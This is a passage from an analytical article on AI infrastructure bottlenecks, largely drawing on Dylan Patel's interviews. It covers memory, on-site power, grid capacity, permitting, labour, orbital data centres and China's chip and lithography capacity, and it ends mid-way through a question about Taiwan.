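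Rasgon said that investors fear the opposite, a glut after 2028 when many new fabs open at once. He thinks this is one reason memory companies' shares are cheap relative to their profits. The main difference between the two predictions is how fast AI demand grows. If demand keeps doubling, new fabs won't catch up, and a lack of EUV machines could limit what they produce. If demand growth slows to 20 or 30% a year, the rate at which supply has been growing, the new fabs would push prices down quickly, as in 2023.

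Phones won't be as plentiful or as cheap as before, even if the memory shortage eases on time. IDC expects 982 million phones to ship in 2028, only 3.1% more than in 2027. Nabila Popal of IDC told China Daily that prices wouldn't return to 2025 levels even after the crisis.

### Building memory upwards

The host wondered whether memory makers could do without EUV by building DRAM in three dimensions, as they already do with flash. HBM is a stack of separate dies, each with a single layer of memory cells. In 3D DRAM, one die would contain many layers of cells, so the same area of wafer would hold far more bits.

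Patel thinks this will very likely happen, by the end of the decade or early in the next one. The makers plan an intermediate step first, which would shrink the area of a DRAM cell from today's 6F² to 4F², where F is the size of the smallest feature the factory can print. With the same F, that fits 1.5 times as many cells on a wafer, equivalent to about two years of supply growth at the current rate.

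3D DRAM would still use EUV, though the host had hoped it wouldn't. Patel says all the makers plan to keep using EUV because many stacked layers have to line up very precisely, but each EUV pass would produce many more bits. Lithography now accounts for a percentage in the high teens of a DRAM wafer's cost, and he expects that share to exceed 20% before 3D DRAM arrives and then fall steeply. A given number of EUV machines could then support more AI chips, since memory accounts for about 1.4 of the 3.4 machines needed for a gigawatt of Rubin.

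The switch to 3D DRAM would come too late for the present shortage, and at first it could make supply tighter. A fab for 3D DRAM needs a very different mix of machines, with many more for depositing and etching layers. Memory makers would have to refit existing lines, which would produce nothing in the meantime, or put the new machines in clean rooms they could otherwise use for ordinary DRAM.

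## Power on the ground and data centres in orbit

Data centres need processors, memory and electricity, and Patel thinks electricity is the easiest of these three bottlenecks to remove, because builders can choose from many kinds of generator and can afford the expensive ones. At the October 2026 panel, by 李's account, he still treated substrates and memory as harder problems than power.

### How much power plant a gigawatt needs

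A gigawatt of AI servers needs well over a gigawatt of generating capacity. Patel adds 20 to 30% for cooling and losses. Turbines also can't run at full output all year, so planners on PJM, a grid that covers parts of the Midwest and Northeast, assume that they deliver about 90% of their rated output. The planners also want roughly 20% more capacity than they expect to use. Together these allowances come to 1.6 gigawatts of generators per gigawatt of servers (1.2 ÷ 0.9 × 1.2), or 1.7 with the higher figure for cooling and losses.

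*How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes a real project with almost the same ratio. The campus, in Shackelford County, Texas, has 2.3 gigawatts of gas engines for 1.4 gigawatts of servers, or 1.64 to one. Most of the extra capacity covers cooling on hot days, and the rest keeps the site running when engines fail or need maintenance.

At 1.64 gigawatts of generators for each gigawatt added, the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects America to add in 2026 need 33 gigawatts of generators. His worldwide ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year by 2030 would need about 330. He says more than 70% of AI data centres are in the United States. If that continues, America would have to add 230 gigawatts of generating capacity a year, or 30% of the country's summer peak demand of 777 gigawatts.

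### Many kinds of generator

The most efficient type of gas plant is the combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second. Patel counts three companies that make large turbines for these plants: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi. Doosan, a Korean company, has recently become a fourth. The host recalled from a report by Patel's firm that the first three could together produce about 60 gigawatts of capacity a year for all customers.

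Turbine makers have sold most of their output years ahead. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Even at the 24 gigawatts a year that GE Vernova plans to reach, its backlog would take nearly five years to fill. Turbine makers are cautious for the same reason as memory makers. GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001, and then the dot-com bubble burst and orders dried up.

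Patel says buyers facing the queue should "just be inefficient" and buy something else. The figures in the table come from Pandey and colleagues in December 2025, except for the combined-cycle price, which comes from the host.

| Generator | Cost per kilowatt | Time to get one |
|---|---|---|
| Large combined-cycle turbine | $1,500 | Years of waiting, then about two years to build |
| Industrial gas turbine | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
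| Aeroderivative turbine (a jet engine on the ground) | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Piston engine | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |
| Fuel cell | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install |

Piston engines have turned out to be the most important alternative. They work at lower temperatures than turbines, so most of their parts can be made from ordinary steel, iron and aluminium. Turbine blades need exotic alloys, and four Western companies make most of them. Patel pointed out in March that makers of car and ship engines have spare capacity. In his mid-2026 interview with Sequoia, he suggested converting truck engines to gas and hiring car mechanics to maintain them. Anthropic and Meta have each already ordered 300 to 500 megawatts of generators from Enchanted Rock, whose half-megawatt units use an engine derived from a truck's.

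The disadvantage is the number of machines to maintain. The Shackelford County campus has more than 500 engines. If each one needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, the staff will have to do about 45 a week.

In March Patel's firm was tracking 16 makers of gas-fired equipment. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counted 22 in September that had won large orders for off-grid data centres. "Behind the meter" means that a data centre generates power on its own site instead of drawing it from the public grid. Buyers had placed firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site generating equipment for AI, including about 20 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026. At 1.64 gigawatts of generators per gigawatt of servers, the full 75 gigawatts can run 46 gigawatts of servers.

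Very little on-site generation is running yet. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about three gigawatts of American servers by the end of 2026. The grid still supplies nearly all the rest, so the evidence for Patel's claim is mainly orders.

### What expensive electricity adds to a chip

Patel said that if an AI company paid as much as $3,500 per kilowatt for generators instead of $1,500, the cost of a GPU would rise by only a few cents an hour. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so the extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds $2,800 per chip. Over five years, or 43,800 hours, that is 6.4 cents an hour.

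This leaves out cooling and spare generators. At 1.64 to one, each H100 needs 2.3 kilowatts of generating capacity, and the extra cost is 10.5 cents an hour. The five-year cost of owning the chip would rise from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50, and the gross margin on renting it out at $2 would fall from 30% to 25%. Interest would add to the cost, but a power plant should also last much longer than five years.

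A simple turbine burns 50 to 80% more gas than a combined-cycle plant to generate the same electricity. If gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, the extra fuel adds another two to four cents an hour for each H100. But simple turbines cost far less than $3,500 per kilowatt, and fuel cells, which do cost that much, are about as efficient as combined-cycle plants. A buyer would therefore rarely pay both the full $3,500 per kilowatt and the full extra fuel cost.

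Patel also said that doubling the price of electricity would raise the H100's cost by ten cents an hour. That implies a price of about 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is low. Foxconn's estimate of $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt for electricity is equivalent to about 21 cents an hour for an H100, or 15% of its cost. Even at that rate, doubling the price of electricity would raise the H100's cost to only $1.61 an hour, and labs were paying up to $2.40 in March.

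Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a complete on-site plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of servers, a tenth of what the gigawatt costs to build. That expense is easy to justify if the plant lets the servers start running sooner, because a gigawatt that rents for $12 billion a year earns $5 billion in five months, and a grid connection can take years.

### Is a fifth of the grid really idle?

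Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoon of the year, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Patel said that peak demand is 10 to 20% above the average. If batteries and peaking plants (plants that run only when demand is highest) covered the peaks, data centres could use the idle capacity all year. He estimated that this would free 20% of a grid of about a terawatt, or 200 gigawatts.

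He understated how uneven demand is. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, used nine years of hourly data from 22 American grid regions and found that average demand was only 53% of the peak, which puts the peak almost 90% above the average. But a data centre runs day and night, so it can't use capacity that is free only overnight.

The Duke researchers calculated how much constant new demand the regions could serve if the new customers cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed a region's past seasonal peak. A customer can cut back by running fewer servers or by switching to a battery or generator, so the calculation is a fair test of Patel's idea.

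| Share of new customers' annual electricity cut | New demand the grid can serve | Hours a year with some cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 |

In theory, 200 gigawatts is possible, but only with cuts in around 1,600 hours a year. Patel described the peak as "a few hours over a few days", and if cuts were limited to roughly that, the grid would have room for about 76 gigawatts. After cooling and losses, that would run about 60 gigawatts of servers, still three times what he expects America to add in 2026.

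The smaller cuts would cost very little. If a gigawatt of compute rents for $12 billion a year, switching off servers for 0.5% of the time would lose $60 million a year. Most cuts would also be short and partial. At the 0.5% level they last 2.1 hours on average, which a large battery could cover.

Transmission is the greater difficulty. Norris and colleagues left it out, and a region can have plenty of spare generation but no power line that can carry it to the data centre. They warn against reading the results as the amount the grid can really take. But they also left out the reserve capacity that grid operators keep above past peaks, which would make the true figure higher. In a follow-up, Duke's Nicholas Institute (2026) also called for studies that go beyond its stylised scenarios and reflect the limits of real power systems.

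Getting permission is also slow, as Patel acknowledged. Pandey and colleagues found that data centre developers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts a month, while the grid operator had approved just over one gigawatt in a year. Texas has started to allow flexible connections. By May 2026 it had approved two arrangements in which a data centre shares a site with an existing power plant. When the grid operator gives the order, the data centre has 30 minutes to cut its power use or switch to backup, and the plant must send its full output to the grid.

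### Until 2028, and after

Grid headroom and on-site plants together look sufficient for the next two years, if the equipment arrives on time. According to 李, Patel expects America to have about 35 gigawatts of data centres under construction in 2027. Suppose all of it starts up that year and another 56 gigawatts follows in 2028, which is 70% of the 80 gigawatts he gave as an upper bound for the world. On-site generators already on order could run 46 of these 91 gigawatts. The other 45 would draw about 59 gigawatts from the grid, less than the 76 gigawatts of headroom that the Duke study found with the smallest cuts.

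Deliveries of on-site equipment would have to speed up for on-site power to go from supplying three gigawatts of servers at the end of 2026 to 46 gigawatts two years later. Patel's firm expects something on this scale. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast that on-site power will serve more than half of the data centres that America adds in 2028.

The same calculation doesn't work for 2030 if chip production reaches 200 gigawatts a year. America's 70% would be 140 gigawatts of servers. Patel expects about half of new capacity to use on-site power by then, which would take 115 gigawatts of generators a year, nearly twice what the three big turbine makers could produce for the whole world. The other half would draw 91 gigawatts from the grid every year. EUV machines limit how many chips can be made each year, but builders can use the grid's spare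 capacity only once, so Patel's 200 gigawatts of it would last about two years.

Engines, fuel cells, solar panels and batteries would have to supply the rest. Patel said each source will provide tens of gigawatts and all of them together hundreds, but that also seems to be a total for the decade. Some makers are expanding quickly. INNIO, which supplies the engines in Shackelford County, plans to raise production from 3.5 gigawatts a year to about 10 by 2030. Builders could also put more data centres abroad, and Patel mentioned Australia, Malaysia, Indonesia and India. His claim that power won't be the limit is therefore well supported for the years when he expects shortages of clean rooms and then EUV machines, but much weaker if chipmakers solve those shortages.

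### Permits and neighbours

Any plant that burns gas emits nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, and needs an air permit. Under federal rules, a simple gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year must go through a major review, which can add years. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that even with good emission controls, a plant reaches this limit at about 259 megawatts, which is a fraction of what a gigawatt campus needs.

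Developers therefore look for places where it is easy to get power plants approved. Musk's xAI put its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the power plant nearby in Mississippi. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to a year without an air permit, a decision opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant. In Texas, a proposed 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant received authorisation in 26 days for a $900 fee.

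Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where Oracle is building 1.3 gigawatts of servers for OpenAI, has had trouble with both its permits and its gas pipeline. The developer first divided the turbines into two plants and asked for emission limits just under the 250-ton threshold for each. The state's regulator considered limits that close to the threshold unenforceable. The developer lowered them slightly, but after more than 7,000 public comments it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide. In August the state's supreme court halted the new permit proceedings. The pipeline is also late, and Holbrook and colleagues don't expect the site to reach full power until mid-2028.

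Local voters have become another obstacle. They sided against data centres in almost all the local votes held on 3 November, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states.

Patel's reply to such problems is that America is large and has 50 states. He gives remote parts of Texas, Wyoming and New Mexico as examples of easy places to build, where a developer can bring in workers for three to 12 months and house them temporarily. Local votes don't refute this, because if one county bans a project, a developer can still look in the next one. They do make the search longer, and a site with its own gas plant gives neighbours more to object to than one that uses the grid. A restriction across the whole of Texas would do far more damage than 41 local ones, since Texas is due to host more on-site power than any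 other state.

### Who will build it

The host had heard that about 5,000 people worked at the 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, that Crusoe is building for OpenAI. At that rate, about 4,200 people per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would take more than 400,000 people. He put the number of US electricians at about 800,000.

Patel agreed that labour is a "humongous constraint". He expects electricians' wages to double or triple again and America to bring in skilled workers from Europe. Higher wages alone wouldn't stop the build-out. If each of the 4,200 people costs $150,000 a year, their pay comes to about $630 million per gigawatt, and doubling it would add little more than 1% to the $50 billion. But training workers takes time, however much an employer pays.

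Patel's main solution is to move on-site construction work into factories, largely in Asia. Today, workers on the site connect each rack to power, cooling and the network. A factory could instead deliver a two-megawatt block that converts high-voltage electricity into the form the racks use, or a row of racks on one frame with the cables and pipes already installed.

Holbrook and colleagues say that this kind of prefabrication cuts on-site labour by about 63% and licensed electricians' hours by about 85%. The table applies those figures to the Abilene ratio. Electricians account for about 30% of the hours on a site.

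| New servers a year | Workers, built on site | Of whom electricians | Workers, with factory modules | Of whom electricians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 GW | 146,000 | 44,000 | 54,000 | 7,000 |
| 140 GW | 583,000 | 175,000 | 216,000 | 26,000 |

These numbers are probably too low, because they assume that each gigawatt needs its workers for only one year and may leave out some of the people who build power plants. SemiAnalysis's own labour model projects a shortage of 288,000 workers in 2027, almost twice the 146,000 in the table. Prefabrication would still make a large difference, but builders have to adopt it first, and Patel warned that those who switch early may face delays while they learn.

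The choice of generator also affects which skilled trades a project needs. Large combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200 of them. Piston engines don't need boilermakers but do need electricians, whom the data centre also needs. Fuel cells need the fewest scarce trades, which partly makes up for their price.

### The case for orbit

Elon Musk wants to avoid these problems by putting the chips on satellites. His company SpaceX would launch them, so he has an interest in the idea. According to the host, Musk argues that even with enough turbines, nobody will get permits for hundreds of gigawatts of power plants and data centres on Earth.

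A solar panel on a suitable orbit also produces about five times as much electricity as a fixed panel in a sunny desert, and it needs no battery for the night because it is almost never in the Earth's shadow. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, while the desert panel receives about 250 on average, once nights and clouds are included. In Sequoia's interview *Greetings, Earthlings*, Philip Johnston of the startup Starcloud says he expects computing in space to become cheaper as launch costs fall, while land and power on Earth become more expensive.

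Patel accepts that power in space is "basically free", but he doesn't think that matters much while chips are scarce. EUV machines limit how many chips the world can make, so satellites can't add to the total. They can make each chip cheaper to run, but electricity is only 10 to 15% of the cost.

### Six months late

Sending chips to orbit takes time they could have spent working. Patel says about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need servicing after installation. Some only need unplugging and plugging back in, while others have to go back to the manufacturer. Musk argues that chips rarely fail after an initial period. Patel replies that the company would then have to test the chips on the ground, take the system apart, load it onto a rocket and start it again in space. If that takes six months, it uses up 10% of a five-year life.

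The delay may cost as much as the free electricity saves. By Foxconn's estimate, five years of electricity for a gigawatt costs $6.5 billion. A six-month delay loses $5 to 6.5 billion in rent, at $10 to 13 billion a year. Patel thinks the first six months are also the most valuable, because computing is scarcer now than it will be later.

Six months is only Patel's guess, though. An operator could avoid disassembly by building each satellite around its chips and testing it as a complete unit. Patel says some cloud companies on the ground also need six months to get their GPUs running. But a cloud company can get better at this, and it can send a technician if a server breaks later.

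### Lasers between satellites

A rack of 72 GPUs draws about 130 kilowatts, roughly as much as the solar arrays of the International Space Station can supply. If each satellite carries one rack, a gigawatt of capacity requires about 7,700 satellites that have to exchange data with one another.

The host noted that SpaceX's Starlink satellites already communicate by laser at 100 gigabits a second. He thought that was fairly close to InfiniBand, a network used in data centres, which he put at 400 gigabytes a second, though he meant gigabits. Patel pointed out that each GPU has its own link at that speed. A rack of 72 GPUs therefore has 28,800 gigabits a second, which would take 288 of those lasers to match. Patel said the link speed doubled with Blackwell and doubles again with Rubin, which raises the number of lasers to 1,152.

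A model that fits on one satellite would need far less than this, since users send and receive only text. The host thought orbit was more plausible for such models. Patel answered that labs often spread a model over several racks and are moving towards hundreds or thousands of experts on as many chips. Training large models needs even more traffic between racks. Networking already accounts for 15 to 20% of the cost of a cluster on the ground, where companies buy simple optical parts made by the million. Those parts fail more often than the GPUs do, and technicians regularly unplug and clean them.

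### Radiators

A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can cool itself only by radiating. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates. For a flat panel that radiates from both sides,

*P* = 2 × *ε* × *σ* × *A* × *T*⁴,

where *A* is the area of the panel, *T* its temperature in kelvin, *ε* its emissivity (0.9 for a good radiator) and *σ* a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. For a gigawatt of heat this gives:

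| Radiator temperature | Heat radiated per square metre of panel | Area for a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 827 W | 1.21 km² |
| 57 °C | 1,210 W | 0.83 km² |
| 77 °C | 1,532 W | 0.65 km² |

Heat from the Earth and the Sun would increase these areas somewhat. At 57 °C, the radiators would cover a square about 900 metres across. Solar panels that turn 30% of sunlight into electricity would need about 2.5 square kilometres to produce the same gigawatt, about three times the radiators' area. The radiators are therefore a large part of the satellite, but they aren't an absurd addition when it already needs so many solar panels.

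The host thought that future chips with more watts per square millimetre might suit space well, because they would run hotter and radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature. Patel pointed out that designers can make chips denser but can't let them run hotter, so the radiator stays at the same temperature and needs the same area per watt. The hard part is moving the heat from a tiny piece of silicon to the radiator. If only data centres on the ground can do this, only they will get the 20% performance gain that Patel thinks possible, which would be worth more than free electricity.

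### Launches and costs

In February 2026 Patel estimated that a gigawatt in orbit would take about 150 launches of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, according to TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on space data centers, the TSMC bottleneck returning in 2027* (2026). At 100 tonnes per launch, they would carry 15,000 tonnes. Nvidia's current rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so 7,700 of them would weigh more than 10,000 tonnes. That would leave less than 5,000 tonnes for more than three square kilometres of solar panels and radiators, or about 1.4 kilograms per square metre. The satellites would need much lighter racks than data centres use, very thin panels, or a bigger rocket.

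Over five years, putting a gigawatt in orbit saves about $6.5 billion in electricity and $4 billion in building costs, counting five years' share of a building that would have lasted 20. An operator could therefore afford to spend about $10.5 billion, or $1.4 million for each of the 7,700 satellites, including launch but not chips. A six-month delay reduces this to between $500,000 and $700,000 per satellite, which would have to cover building and launching a satellite with as much power as the space station.

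These savings would grow if chips became cheaper. Patel says electricity could rise to 30% of a cluster's cost if companies move to their own chips or Nvidia's profit margins fall. He thinks chipmakers and their suppliers may catch up with demand by about 2035. In his view, data centres in orbit will make sense once chips are plentiful and the main limits are land, permits and power on Earth.

### How soon

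In his mid-2026 interview with Sequoia, a large investor in SpaceX, Patel said he expects less than 1% of new computing capacity to go into orbit in 2030, and probably more than half in 2040.

The first forecast is not especially pessimistic, since one per cent of 200 gigawatts is two gigawatts, which would take 300 Starship launches in a year. Musk's goal of launching 100 gigawatts a year by 2028 or 2029 would take 15,000 launches a year, about 41 a day.

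Patel expects the world to use terawatts of computing by 2040. If it adds one terawatt that year and half of it goes into space, SpaceX and its rivals would have to launch 75,000 times, or once every seven minutes, unless chips do far more per kilogram or rockets carry much more. He expects some computing to go into space because he thinks there is a limit to how much power people can build on land. But he also argued in March that the world could learn to add a terawatt of power a year on the ground. If he is right, data centres in orbit would have to be cheaper than those on land to be worth building.

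Actual projects have been tiny by comparison. Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025, while a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 700,000 of them. Google announced Project Suncatcher the same month and plans to start by launching two test satellites carrying TPUs by early 2027. SpaceX, which has the largest plans, asked the US Federal Communications Commission in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data centre satellites.

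## China's chip industry and the risk to Taiwan

The chips in Patel's forecasts come from a supply chain that spans the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Europe. Export controls keep Nvidia's best chips and ASML's EUV machines out of China, which is trying to build a complete supply chain of its own. In March the host asked when China's capacity for mass production might make up for its older technology, and Patel's answer depended on how soon AI pays off.

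### A fast payoff and a slow one

The host summed up the answer as "fast timelines, the US wins; long timelines, China wins". Patel gave these reasons for the first half:

1. American labs earn revenue from their compute and use it to pay for more. Anthropic was earning $20 billion a year on about $50 billion of equipment. If its revenue grew tenfold again, no Chinese lab would have the hardware to match it.
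2. Chinese labs have kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. That gets harder when American labs sell finished work and hide the reasoning behind it.
3. With more compute on one side and less to copy on the other, the models should drift apart.

If AI pays off slowly, American companies will have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres with middling returns. Meanwhile China could finish its domestic supply chain and then produce more than the West.

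Patel added that the American case only requires revenue to compound fast enough to show up in economic growth. It doesn't require AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do. He didn't name a year when the advantage would switch, and said any estimate for 2035 would have huge error bars.

The slow scenario assumes that China would keep investing even if poor returns discouraged Americans. That is plausible, because Beijing wants self-sufficiency in chips for political reasons too. In August Patel said China subsidises its chip industry more than the rest of the world combined. But a lead in AI chips is also worth less if AI disappoints.

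### How much compute China has

Patel said in August 2026 that China's share of the world's new computing capacity had fallen from 30–35% in 2022 to less than 10%, while the American share had risen from 45–50% to 70%.

Satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, support this conclusion. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the campus's power capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that its computing power equals that of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of what SpaceX has at Colossus 2. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 12% of Colossus 2. This compares only one site in each country, but they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match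 or slightly exceed Horinger.

The table puts the site next to some larger totals.

| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 |
| All the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Foreign cloud capacity that China uses in 2026 | 1 million |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million |
| China's target for its total AI computing in 2030 | about 9.8 million |
| All the AI chips Nvidia ships in 2026 | 23 million |

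The estimates for Huawei and Nvidia come from Epoch AI, and the Chinese target of 9,800 exaflops comes from *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). The conversion assumes that the target counts 16-bit operations. If so, the computing power China hopes to have in 2030 is less than half of what Nvidia ships in 2026 alone.

China's share of gigawatts overstates its share of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power draw of Horinger's servers at 170 megawatts, which works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A megawatt of Nvidia's GB300 chips provides about 1,200. A megawatt of Chinese chips therefore provides about 40% as much computing as a megawatt of American ones. Patel used the same ratio in August, when he said that 50 gigawatts of mostly Chinese chips would be equivalent to 20 gigawatts of American ones.

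China has the buildings and power for AI data centres but lacks the chips to fill them. In the October 2024 conversation, Patel thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of Chinese data centres of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States.

China can rent computing from foreign clouds to make up for some of the chips it can't buy. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that this access will grow from the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's output for the year. A change in American export policy could also increase China's supply. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in one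 year would give it more computing than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese labs can also use Chinese chips. Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Each does about half as much 8-bit calculation as an H100, so the site would have roughly as much computing power as Horinger. It would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. It is less clear how well Chinese chips can train a leading model. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

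### Have the models drifted apart?

By autumn, little public evidence supported Patel's prediction that Chinese models would fall behind. In September, Everlyn and colleagues described China as "at the frontier of the global model race" in an article for Patel's own firm.

He had offered an explanation the month before. Leading Chinese labs, apart from ByteDance, have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each. The main stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Labs use about 50% of their compute for experiments, 10% to train the models they release and 40% to serve customers. A Chinese lab therefore has barely enough compute for one large training run, and can do very few of the experiments that make the next model better.

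Patel expects the shortage to matter more as AI takes over research and as training uses more of the compute. Public comparisons in August also made Chinese models look closer to American ones than they were, because American labs were holding back their best models. But he also saw a risk for the United States, where politicians were starting to restrict AI and data centres. He didn't think China would do the same.

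### Chinese lithography

All of China's 7 nm and 14 nm factories use DUV machines from ASML, according to Patel. In March he was sure that China would be able to make DUV machines entirely by itself by 2030. He thought it might build around 100 a year by then, compared with the hundreds that ASML makes, but he called this estimate "a shot in the dark".

China has since begun producing its own immersion DUV machines. In July, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company. It reportedly plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. To reach 100 in 2030, it would then have to increase output by 71% a year, less than the fourfold increase planned for 2027.

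Doing without foreign parts looks harder than reaching 100 machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) reports that many critical components come from Japan, and that late deliveries limited output to about five machines in 2026. Chinese toolmakers supply more than 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that Chinese fabs buy, but only 18% of the lithography equipment.

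Nobody has published the new machine's speed or accuracy. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has been testing an earlier Chinese model since 2025. The Financial Times compared that model to one ASML introduced in 2008. JPMorgan analysts noted that a factory needs a machine to stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers, and that making a handful of machines doesn't prove they can do this.

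China therefore still depends on the ASML machines it already has. The MATCH Act, which was introduced in the US Congress in April and had not become law as of August, would ban the sale and servicing of immersion machines for the main Chinese chipmakers. The servicing ban could do more damage, because it would affect every advanced chip that SMIC makes today.

Patel expected China to have working EUV machines by 2030, but not many of them. He called the stage between building a working machine and producing many of them "production hell". ASML took five to seven years to get through it because its first working machines weren't accurate, fast or reliable enough for a factory.

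The Chinese prototype is at an earlier stage. Engineers completed it in Shenzhen in early 2025, and by August 2026 it could produce EUV light but had not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. The government wants working chips from it by 2028. China has had trouble copying the West's precision optics, and people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to a Reuters report carried by SemiWiki. If China then needs as long as ASML did, mass production would start between 2033 and 2037. China could be quicker, since it knows the design works, employs at least one prominent former ASML researcher and can study parts from old machines.

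China's EUV light sources are still much weaker than ASML's. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production sources deliver about 600. In October the startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that uses 90% Chinese parts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. With the same optics and photoresist, an exposure that takes ten seconds at 600 watts would take a minute at 100 watts and almost seven minutes at 15.

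### Memory runs out first

Without EUV, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does on the N3 version that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay near twice SMIC's until 2030 as both companies improve.

But Huawei's tightest limit in 2026 is HBM, the same component that held back Nvidia in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, in four groups:

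- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, probably because HBM is so scarce;
- 430,000 use Korean HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier;
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its computing output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. A fully domestic supply chain would therefore make China less dependent on foreign suppliers but leave it with less compute for some years.

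Patel is more optimistic about Chinese production than Epoch AI is. In August he said new factories at SMIC and the memory maker CXMT would let China add 5 to 10 gigawatts of domestic chips in 2028, for a total of up to 30 gigawatts of AI compute. He called 50 gigawatts of additions in 2029, including some foreign chips, "completely reasonable".

The forecast for 2029 is hard to fit with his other forecasts. He expects the whole world to add 90 to 100 gigawatts that year. If China added 50 of those, everyone else would add 40 to 50, less than the roughly 60 they would add in 2028. Either the world total is too low or 50 gigawatts is close to the most China could add.

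The host concluded that, after adjusting for quality, the leading American lab might have more compute in 2028 than all of China would have in 2029 or even 2030. With a 40% quality adjustment, China's 30 gigawatts in 2028 would count as 12, and another 20 would bring it to 32 in 2029. A lab with 50 gigawatts would be well above 32. But the reported figure for Anthropic in 2028 is a little over 15 gigawatts, which would be more than China's 12 that year but less than its 32 in 2029.

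### If Huawei could use TSMC

Patel thinks Huawei could beat Nvidia's Rubin if it had access to TSMC's 3 nm process. Huawei has strong software engineers and AI researchers, its own factories and customers, and a networking business that is older than its AI business. It also launched a 7 nm AI chip, the Ascend 910, in August 2019, about nine months before Nvidia's A100 (Patel recalled four months). The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC. Patel believes Huawei would have overtaken Apple as TSMC's largest customer without the ban.

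Huawei's current products support the part about networking. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips in one scale-up domain, while Nvidia's rack connects 72.

The processor comparison is weaker evidence for Patel's claim. Nvidia's B300 performs 4-bit calculations 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. About a factor of two comes from silicon area, since Huawei made its dies smaller, probably to get more working ones from SMIC's process. TSMC's 3 nm process would also double the number of transistors in a given area. If performance rose in proportion to area and transistor density, a larger Ascend made on that process would be four times as fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach 17.5-fold in 2027, so Nvidia would still be more than four times as fast as the improved Ascend. Patel's claim is more believable if Huawei had never lost access to TSMC and had spent those years designing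 for its best processes.

### If Taiwan's factories stopped

TSMC makes its most advanced chips mostly in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The host asked whether the United States could reduce the risk by planning to fly out TSMC's process engineers during a blockade, since the EUV machines would be too difficult to move.

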